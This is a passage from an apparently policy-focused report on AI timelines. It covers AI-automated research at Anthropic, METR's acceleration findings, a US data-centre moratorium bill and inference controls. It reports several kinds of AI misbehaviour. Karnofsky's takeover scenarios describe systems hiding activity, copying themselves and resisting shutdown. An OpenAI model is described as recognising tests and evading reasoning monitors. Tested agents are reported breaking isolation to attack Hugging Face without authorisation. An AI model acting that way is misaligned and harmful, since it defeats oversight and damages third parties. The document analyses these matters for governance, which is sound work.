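The extra cost also applies only to tasks that need it. *Counting AGIs* points out that a well-designed system answers easy questions at once and saves long reasoning for hard ones. Ord himself gives the example of spending 1,000 times the normal amount on a deep mathematical problem and nothing extra on an intuitive one. So the same model could be plentiful for office work but scarce for research. Someone with a single valuable target, such as a bank's computer system, might pay for one very expensive run.

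If Ord is right, stolen and open-weight models also become less dangerous, because a thief or a downloader would still have to pay for the inference. That cost would limit large-scale use, but it would offer less protection against a thief who needs the model for only one job.

### When the extra inference happens during training

Ord separates inference at deployment, which the operator pays for every time the model does a task, from inference during training, which the developer pays for once. During training, the developer lets a model reason at great length, collects the good results and trains a new model to produce them directly, a step researchers call distillation. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model.

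AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, shows how much a program can improve by learning from its own searches. In each round, it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible continuations before each move. DeepMind then trained the program's neural network to predict the search's choices without searching. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it stopped improving. Its rating with search was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players.

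If this works for language models, reasoning that needs many tokens will not slow the move to mass use. A developer could use 100 times the tokens per task during training, then distil the results into a model that needs only the usual number. The developer would start with all 104,000 copies, or more if it had bought extra chips for the training. Outsiders would also see less, because the token-heavy stage happens inside the company. Ord therefore recommends rules that make companies disclose what their current models can do and what they plan next.

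AlphaGo Zero also gives a reason for doubt. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional, so distillation had captured only part of what the search added. If a language model followed the same pattern, its developer might have many competent copies and a few brilliant ones. Ord adds that the method might reach a limit quickly in language models or need years of engineering. Every game of Go also has a clear winner, which helps a great deal in training, but most office work has no comparably clear result.

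### How fast people and firms adopt AI

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and over 200 million by August 2024, according to *Counting AGIs*. Use has kept growing, and Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million users of the leading systems. People can start using a chatbot in a minute by opening a website, and once hundreds of millions use it regularly, the company can give them a new model overnight.

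Firms are adopting AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026, a gain of half a percentage point a month. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031, but adoption rarely grows steadily. The survey counts a firm as using AI whether one employee uses a chatbot or a whole department is fully automated, so it is weak evidence of how much work AI is doing.

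In a 2026 survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five American workers said that AI now did work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of the jobs AI could most easily automate, such as data entry and bookkeeping. People in these jobs gave AI three times as many suitable tasks as people whose work is harder to automate, but they still didn't use it for much of the work it could do.

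OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns that this lag can lead people to overstate the immediate disruption and understate the long-run effects. OpenAI has a commercial interest in calming fears about jobs, but the gap it describes fits the Census figures. One of its economists, quoted in IT Brief UK, calls the gap a "capability overhang". Like other overhangs, it could shrink suddenly. If someone built products that made existing models much easier to use, adoption could jump without a new model, and a regulator watching only for new models would miss it.

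*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow adoption. It compares AI with electricity and the internet. Inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt them are separate processes, and adoption lags furthest behind in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals and airlines have to test a tool, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before they rely on it. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and advises governments to improve resilience and promote diffusion. Resilience is society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse, for example through stronger checks in banks and hospitals.

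On this account, governments have time to act at the point of use. A medical regulator can decide whether a hospital may let a model prescribe drugs without knowing how a company trained it. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the figures on ChatGPT by distinguishing access to a tool from its integration into work. The evidence on firms supports this distinction, though it suggests a lag of years more clearly than one of decades.

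### Harms that need users and harms that need only copies

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. Mass unemployment is the clearest example, because employers have to reorganise their work before they can replace many of their staff. Dangerous reliance on AI in medicine or transport is another. Surveys and early accidents can give warning years ahead, which leaves time for deployment-stage controls even if a government needs a year or two to pass them. A jump in adoption would shorten that period, but it would be highly visible.

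Fraud and propaganda need many copies of the model, but the victims don't have to adopt anything, because phones, email and social networks already reach them. The model's operator can cut off a criminal customer, and banks can delay suspicious payments, so controls at the point of use still help if they are in place beforehand. If operators and banks waited for the first wave of fraud, they would have to respond in the time it takes to send a few million messages.

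A cyberattack may need even less, since a few hundred copies could search for weaknesses in a company's software, and one success might be enough. The cost Ord describes gives some protection against attacks on thousands of small targets, but little against an attack on a valuable one. The developer can still switch off copies on its own servers, but if the attacker has the weights, officials have to find the chips running the copies before they can shut them down. In that case, the useful time for control is before the model is released or stolen. Automated AI research also needs copies but no customers, since before anyone outside a company has used its new model, the company can put it to work on the next one.

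Karnofsky describes a version of each kind. In one, people use AI systems throughout the economy and let them operate robots and weapons, and the systems wait until they can win before turning on their users. That takes years of adoption, and governments could refuse to hand over the weapons. In the other, people are cautious and run few copies, but a single system breaks into servers or gets human helpers to rent them, makes money and copies itself. Karnofsky accepts that people could unplug the machines, but he thinks the systems could hide what they were doing or find premises safe from shutdown. This second version requires chips that the system or its helpers can take or rent without attracting attention. If computing is as scarce as Epoch AI expects, owners are more likely to notice a theft, though they might miss a small one.

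Relying on resilience is difficult too, because defences also have to spread. A security tool that could stop an AI-driven attack does not protect firms that have not installed it. Judging by the Census figures, many firms would take years to do so, and attackers would not have to wait for them. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this is why governments should promote diffusion as well as resilience. That is sensible advice, but to spread defences in time against a model that a company might finish next year, governments would have to start before they knew what the model could do.

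## AI research done by AI inside the laboratories

If a company can use its newest model to build the next one, the timing argument requires only a language model that is good at programming and experiments, and a developer that already owns the chips to run it. The argument then no longer depends on Byrnes's undiscovered learning method.

### How the loop works

Researchers improve a model by thinking of ideas, writing the code to test them and running the tests on chips. At first a new model only writes the code. Later it also starts the experiments, monitors them and suggests what to try next. Because it runs in many copies, one researcher can pursue ten ideas at once. The ideas that work go into the next training run, which produces a better model from the same number of chips. The company gives that model to its researchers, and the next round goes faster if the improvement outweighs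 the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff have handed more of their coding to AI. Until 2023 they wrote their code themselves. They then copied short snippets from chatbots, later let coding agents edit whole files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic says it has not reached the last stage, which it calls recursive self-improvement, in which a model would design and develop its successor without human help.

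A laboratory can use a model in its own research without releasing it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. All three were still unreleased in early November, so a rule that started at release would not yet have applied to any of them. Staff were already using the most capable of the three in their research.

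### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research its model Claude "leads". The figure was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this category in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as work that Claude does from end to end while humans supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures Claude's share of the work, not the speed of research. If the quarter that Claude leads is mostly routine, the next model may arrive hardly any sooner.

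OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* defines this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what needs doing. eWeek points out that OpenAI measured how much work it hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company aims to have an automated AI researcher, which would need much less direction, by March 2028.

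Staff surveys give much higher numbers. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with the previous model. There are good reasons to doubt such answers. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people judge this kind of speed-up badly.

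### METR's investigation

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the speed-up. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on a scale that combines many benchmarks, and looked for a change in the slope. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed.

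METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The slope changed around when Claude became able to program on its own for hours, which fits this explanation.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right about the roadmap, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

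The published evidence is open to other interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Ord also arrives at about 1.4, by a different method. He argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which would produce a single jump in ability without a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that this interpretation was reasonable for the released models, but that the later internal models continue the steeper trend. That favours METR's interpretation, though only for tasks that are easy to grade. Nobody knows whether work that is harder to grade has sped up as much.

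### Anthropic's warning threshold

Anthropic had chosen a warning sign in advance, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. By then, it planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything AI does in its own development.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In September Anthropic still reported no sustained twofold acceleration in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its document on the model's abilities and risks, and estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Soon after METR published its findings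 in November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold and was evaluating the implications.

If METR's suspicion about July is correct, more than three months passed between the crossing and the public acknowledgement, all of which counts towards the response lag. This delay occurred even though the company had defined the warning sign itself, held all the data and invited an outside team to check. A government with none of these advantages would probably have taken longer.

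### When acceleration sustains itself

Research could double in speed and then stay at the new pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out what it would take for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

Their basic model has three quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is high when a developer needs little training compute to reach a given level of ability. Capability, C, is what the resulting models can do. The third quantity is the rate at which researchers improve A. An elasticity states by what percentage one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if:

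(elasticity of the improvement rate to A) + (elasticity of C to A) × (elasticity of the improvement rate to C) > 1

The first term is normally well below 1, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The product represents the help that AI provides, as better algorithms make better models, which then find more algorithms. Suppose the first term is 0.4 and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%. If a 1% gain in capability then speeds up discovery by 0.8%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and growth slows down. If it speeds up discovery by 1.4% instead, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

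Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a small step on that scale, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for the feedback to sustain itself, and that each point has recently raised it by about 9%. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, while the threshold requires a fourfold one. They conclude that the feedback does not yet sustain itself but is getting stronger. The 9% is based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so the doubts about surveys apply here too. METR's later findings do not refute the conclusion, because Anthropic's computing kept growing during the year METR examined.

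*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar condition using a "reproduction number", like the one used for epidemics. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid while the number is below 1. A regulator who waits for visible acceleration may therefore act too late, or react to a spurt that would have faded on its own.

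### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

Software can improve in weeks, but chips take years to order, make and install. If better software were enough to keep research accelerating, several years of progress could happen in one. Researchers at Forethought call this a software intelligence explosion. To assess whether it could happen, they use a number, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles.

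If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The next doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort from twice as many workers, so it lasts 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the previous one. Doublings get shorter if r is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If one doubling took six months, the next would take 17 months at the low end of that range, 5.3 months at the middle value and 3.6 months at the high end. The range therefore includes both an explosion and a loop that soon dies out.

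Critics object that researchers, human or artificial, learn which ideas work by running experiments, and experiments require chips. The slowest part of a process limits its overall speed, so if waiting for experiments takes half of all research time, even infinitely fast programmers could only double the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a mild bottleneck at Anthropic, where code now arrives faster than people can review it.

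Greenblatt uses a less extreme formula, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adopts:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

Under this formula, extra labour always helps, but each addition helps less if the number of chips stays the same. Twelve times the labour would give only about 3.9 times the progress, so part of the gap between what Anthropic's staff report and what METR measured may be real work waiting for chips. The formula also raises the threshold for an explosion when the stock of chips is fixed. If r describes the effect of doubling labour and chips together, it must then exceed 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8.

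Tadepalli uses the formula to question METR's figure of 80%. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to buy them more computing for experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^0.55, or 1.46. On that calculation, AI's direct help accounts for less than half of the gain. Tadepalli infers the extra computing from the company's incentives, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't confirm it or rule it out, because experiments use separate chips. One could also credit AI with the whole gain, since it made the extra chips worth buying. Either way, the practical point for a regulator is that the speed-up would have been much smaller without those chips.

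Who is right depends on how easily labour can replace chips in research, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. A company short of chips can make do with more AI researchers if the elasticity is well above 1, but not if it is close to 0. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, estimated it in 2025 from a decade of data on four leading developers. One version of their model gave about 2.6, while another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, gave roughly 0. The data therefore support either side, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

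Supporters of a software explosion can also argue that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. That would help with small experiments, but the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the benefits of some important methods appear only at large scale. METR saw no bottleneck in computing, data or ideas that was likely to stop further acceleration in the next year. METR's finding is the best evidence against the critics so far, but it covers a company that could keep buying chips, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

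### The schedule in AI 2027

The forecast *AI 2027* shows how little time the loop might leave to respond. In March 2027 its fictional company has an AI that programs better than any human, and in September one that does AI research better than any human. In the worse of its two endings, AI is superintelligent by the end of the year and people have lost any real chance of controlling it.

The company releases only a smaller version of the March model, and not until July. A regulator who began responding at that release would have about two months before the September model and perhaps five before superintelligence. Beginning in March would add four months. That would be enough time for officials who already had the power to inspect a laboratory or halt its work, but probably not for a legislature that still had to grant that power.

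Rodriguez and Mowshowitz both calculate that the speed-up METR found came some months before the forecast date of early 2027. A single milestone is weak support for the later events in the forecast, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But the measurements have changed some experts' minds. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong, and he regards METR's report as strong evidence for superintelligence within one to two years.

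### Proposals to oversee internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is mainly about how AI companies use their own models internally. It proposes that companies extend their safety policies to unreleased models, decide which people and systems may use each one and for what, and share some of this information with governments. These proposals call for supervision but would still let companies automate their research.

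A ban on recursive self-improvement would go further, but it would need a definition of the term. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. A broad definition would forbid what programmers at AI companies do every day, while one that covered only fully automated research would probably take effect too late. METR criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report on similar grounds, saying Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

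A law could refer to speed instead, as Anthropic's threshold does. But a company close to the threshold could easily dispute the measurement, because estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. Tadepalli favours limits on the computing that companies use for research. Officials can count chips, but they would also have to distinguish chips running experiments from those serving customers.

Lorica finds it more practical to require tests of an internal model before the company uses it to build a successor. Such a rule would apply at the right point in the loop and would not need a warning first. He doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough and asks who would set the criteria. The tests are also getting less reliable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that its November model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. In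 some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI says the model is the first it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an unreleased model met that threshold earlier.

Other proposals would make a company offer a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in research. This would slow the loop considerably. Anthropic could not have used the model it finished in July until October at the earliest, and by then it had trained two more. Lorica objects that public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. The rule would also push companies to release their most dangerous models sooner, even though it might be safer not to release them to customers at all.

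Lorica also supports letting independent evaluators examine internal models and safety procedures, and a duty to report serious incidents involving those models. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a lot this way, but Anthropic chose to invite METR and had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published. Some legal duties on internal use already exist. A government evaluator with legal powers could read the redacted evidence in confidence, without giving rivals the roadmap that McCandlish fears.

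## Limits on building data centres and on what they run

To limit the computing that companies use for AI research, officials would have to find out what each chip was doing. A bill in the US Congress would take the simpler approach of stopping companies from building more data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version in June.

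### What the bill would halt

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that meets either of two tests. The first is that somebody develops or runs AI models there "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second is that the site has more than 20 megawatts of power and the equipment AI chips need, meaning either racks that can each draw at least 20 kilowatts or liquid cooling. The second test would cover some machines unrelated to AI, such as large liquid-cooled computers for weather forecasting, but an inspector could apply it without asking what the owner runs. Adjacent sites under the same control count as one, so a company could not avoid the bill by dividing a large data centre into several small neighbouring ones.

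Twenty megawatts is a reasonable threshold, even for someone who cares only about frontier models. By Epoch AI's rough figures, a gigawatt runs about a million chips, so 20 megawatts would run about 20,000. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 30% of that speed, the chips would take a little over six months to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting level in the revoked American order. The ten chips Byrnes has in mind would use far less power, and the bill would cover them only if a court decided they amounted to AI "at scale".

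Under the bill, construction and upgrading "may not commence or proceed" at the sites it covers. The word "proceed" means that builders would also have to stop work on half-finished projects. The bill does not define upgrading, but its definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks, so replacing old chips with faster ones would probably count. If the courts disagreed, owners could keep adding computing power inside their existing buildings. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes only about half a year.

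To keep companies from moving construction abroad, the bill would also ban exports of chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI anywhere, to countries without comparable laws. The United States has not passed such laws either, and the ban would at first cover almost every country. A country with its own chip industry, such as China, could keep building data centres with equipment it makes itself.

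The bill would not limit training, or anything else that companies do in their existing data centres, though it opens with a long list of warnings about AI. One of these is a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

### How the halt would end

The halt would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed one or more laws that met three sets of conditions. Federal officials would have to review and approve AI products before companies released them. Policies would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and give them a share of its gains. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs and have the consent of the communities around them.

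With the first condition, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are using a limit on construction, which officials can enforce by visiting building sites, to obtain a control on release. AI companies badly want new data centres, so they would have a reason to accept an approval system they might otherwise fight.

That plan has some weaknesses. It needs two laws, one to stop construction and another to set up the approvals, and companies could keep releasing models without approval until the second passed. A later majority in Congress could also end the moratorium in return for cheaper electricity, without ever setting up the approvals. And a system that checks products before release would not cover internal use.

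In the meantime, the energy secretary would publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. The report would have to cover water, energy, emissions, noise and wages, among other things, but not the number of chips, the size of training runs or the models in use, so officials would not learn from it whether a data centre's owner was training a frontier model there. Congress could correct this by adding a few items to the list.

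### Where the bill stands

Neither chamber has passed the bill. In March, the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance and reported that most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with the interior secretary that a moratorium would mean waving a "surrender flag" to China. The export ban partly answers this objection because it would slow Chinese data centres that depend on American chips. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs.

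The House version had nine cosponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and on the 17th several current and newly elected members urged Congress to pass the bill at a press conference outside the Capitol, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). But bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January, so the sponsors will have to introduce theirs again.

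Even if Congress passed a halt in construction, President Trump, who wants more data centres, could veto it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone takes part. The sponsors would therefore need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if no Democrat voted with Fetterman. Other members are planning milder laws. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) describes a package that covers electricity costs, water use and secret agreements with local officials but doesn't halt construction.

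### When a freeze would first be felt

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre usually takes one to two years to build, and that the very largest take longer. The fastest exception is Colossus, a data centre for more than 100,000 H100 chips that Elon Musk's company xAI built in 122 days.

Suppose a data centre takes 18 months to build and companies start one every month. If a law bans only new projects, the 18 already under way will open on schedule, and no shortage will appear for a year and a half. A one-year ban would end six months before it had any effect on supply. If companies built as fast as xAI, the gap would appear after four months. The Sanders bill would act sooner because it also stops work in progress. A data centre due to open the next month would stay closed, and the supply of new computing would stop almost at once.

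Training runs could still grow for a while if developers gave training a larger share of the chips they have. Epoch AI estimates that this would let leading developers keep increasing their training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years. That estimate assumes the build-up slows rather than stops, so the growth would end sooner under a freeze. Developers could also rent chips from others. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, so renting all the rest would in principle let them expand 3.3 to 5 times without new data centres. That equals 12 to 16 months of growth at the recent rate of 3.3 times a year. In practice they would get much less, because their rivals need those chips too.

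### How much time a year's freeze would buy

Even some people who share Sanders's fears about AI oppose the bill, because they expect a one-year freeze to delay frontier models by only months. Existing data centres would keep running, and researchers would put more effort into better methods.

A rough calculation supports them. What a developer can achieve depends on its computing capacity multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose that equal multiplications of this product bring equal amounts of progress, that capacity normally grows 3.3 times a year, and that a freeze stops this growth completely for 12 months. The delay is then:

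delay in months = 12 × (1 − log(growth during the freeze) / log(normal growth))

| Assumption about methods | Normal growth in a year | Growth during the freeze | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency rises 2.8 times a year (it doubles every eight months) | 9.3 times | 2.8 times | 6.4 months |
| Efficiency rises 20 times a year, MIRI's central estimate | 66 times | 20 times | 3.4 months |
| Efficiency would rise 2.8 times, but a shortage of chips slows research by a quarter | 9.3 times | 2.2 times | 7.8 months |

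The faster methods improve, the less a freeze on building data centres achieves. All three figures overstate the bill's effect, because they are based on the assumption that no new computing becomes available anywhere in the world. An American law would leave other countries free to build with the chips they already have or can make.

The last row reflects the best reply to the critics, which is that researchers need growing amounts of computing to find better methods. Epoch AI expects a slowdown in construction to mean fewer or smaller experiments, and therefore fewer discoveries. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. In it, software progress scales with the computing available for experiments raised to the power 0.45. If that computing grows 3.3-fold over a year, research ends the year about 1.7 times as fast as it began, and averages about 1.3 times its starting speed.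 With a fixed stock of chips, research stays at its starting speed, and the year yields roughly three-quarters of the usual progress.

The effect could be larger. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable methods bring gains only at large scale, and a developer with no new chips might never discover them. If methods stopped improving altogether, a year's freeze would delay AI by the full year. That is unlikely, because companies could move chips from serving customers to running experiments, and researchers still have many untried ideas. A delay of three to eight months for each year of freeze seems a fair estimate.

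The estimate is less reliable for a freeze of several years. According to Epoch AI, an advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build. If chipmakers postponed new factories because they had lost their customers, the shortage could outlast the law. But an overhang could cancel some of the delay when construction resumed.

### Texas and the local votes

Officials can stop data centres quickly when they already have the power to do so, as Texas did in August. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres that were applying to join the state's electricity grid. The same day, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the grid operator, ERCOT, stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more permission to start drawing power, and suspended a study of the next group of large customers. A data centre can't run without electricity,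 so a pause at this step has an immediate effect however long the building took.

Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) lists Abbott's concerns as the reliability and security of the grid, household bills and water. He was not trying to slow AI, and a company that paid for its own power lines and used less water could satisfy him and still build as much AI computing as before. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that the pause could delay about 300 large data centres but exempted many other projects.

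In September Abbott also halted state environmental permits. Officials began issuing them again in mid-November, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its pause. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

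On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and supported new limits in 40, as National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports. Many are narrow measures, such as a 25-megawatt cap on new sites or a 180-day pause. Their supporters worry about electricity, noise, water and farmland. In Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), an organiser in northern Florida says people bring up utility bills and data centres at almost every door.

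These votes will do little to limit AI computing overall, because a company that one town turns away can build in another. They may help the owners of existing data centres, whose sites become more valuable as new ones become harder to build. A national freeze would help these owners on a much larger scale. It would hurt every developer's plans, but the developers that already owned the most chips would keep their lead, so they might be less eager to bargain for its end than Sanders hopes.

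### Controls inside a running data centre

If companies could not get more chips, they would have to choose between serving customers and doing their own research. A limit on construction leaves that choice to them. They might cut back on serving customers to keep the research going, and the public would then see fewer new products while internal progress continued.

Rules on what operators run could control the use of data centres directly, and much faster than limits on construction, because an operator can stop a program without touching the building. Few such rules exist. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the computing thresholds in European, American and British policy and finds that none of them places any duty on inference. Ansari considers this a serious gap because developers can now make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or by building software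 around it that gives it tools and a memory. They can also put abilities that once needed a data centre into small models that run on ordinary computers, which controls on large providers do not cover.

In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers. Its developers trained it with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, yet it matched the performance that OpenAI had reported for o1. He recommends that companies declare the most reasoning they will allow for each request and run their safety tests at that maximum, since a model that looks harmless when it answers quickly may be much more capable when it reasons for longer. For high-risk uses, companies would also have to keep records of the model's written reasoning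 for auditors. These proposals would be inexpensive to adopt, but the records would help only if this reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer, and researchers have found that it sometimes does not.

Ansari rates 20 possible controls by whether the technology behind each is already in commercial use, mainly at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Group | What the controls do | Examples | In commercial use |
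|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Record what runs and for whom | Counting tokens, identifying customers | 4 of 6 |
| Verification | Give outsiders reason to trust the records | Signed logs of an agent's actions, published test results | 4 of 7 |
| Enforcement | Limit or stop what runs | Caps on use, permissions for agents, off-switches | 7 of 7 |

Fifteen of the 20 therefore have a working technical basis. Cloud companies need most of these anyway, to bill customers and keep out intruders. A government could require companies to count tokens or identify their customers without waiting for new technology.

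The five that are missing would be especially useful to a regulator. One would tell different kinds of work apart by recording which parts of a model were active. Another would measure the electricity each request uses, which no company yet reports. The remaining three would use special hardware or mathematical proofs to show that a particular model had produced a particular answer. Ansari expects the simplest of these within two or three years and the others in five to ten. Until then, a regulator can collect many records from a company but will mostly have to trust that they are accurate.

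How well the controls work therefore depends heavily on who is trying to get around them. Ansari considers four kinds of opponent (the developer of a model, the company that runs it, a user, and someone who retrains or modifies it), each at three levels of skill and resources. No control is adequate in more than five of the 12 resulting cases, although some cases do not apply to every control. The controls work best when the company running the model cooperates and the opponent is a user with modest means, as in much everyday fraud.

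The controls protect less against the dangers of internal use, where a company would be keeping records on itself. They also do little about open-weight models on private machines, which Ansari leaves out of his ratings. Anyone who has the weights can retrain a model to remove its built-in safeguards, and a company that owns chips can refuse service only if the model is running on them. Monitoring every request would also intrude on ordinary users' privacy far more than monitoring a few large training runs.

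The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. Ansari stresses that a rating of "deployable" means only that the technology exists, not that it would withstand a determined opponent. If anything, the count of 15 overstates how ready the controls are.

None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Such a state would own the machines, write the records and decide whether to use the off-switch. Other governments could do little about what it ran, but they could try to limit how many chips it had, as the export ban in Sanders's bill would do.

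## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and other harm done during testing

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was running the agents' models on its own machines, so it had records of their activity and could shut them down.

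### What OpenAI was testing

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to use a specific weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally block such work, to find out the most its models could do. It relied on isolation for safety. Each agent was supposed to work alone, with no direct internet access.

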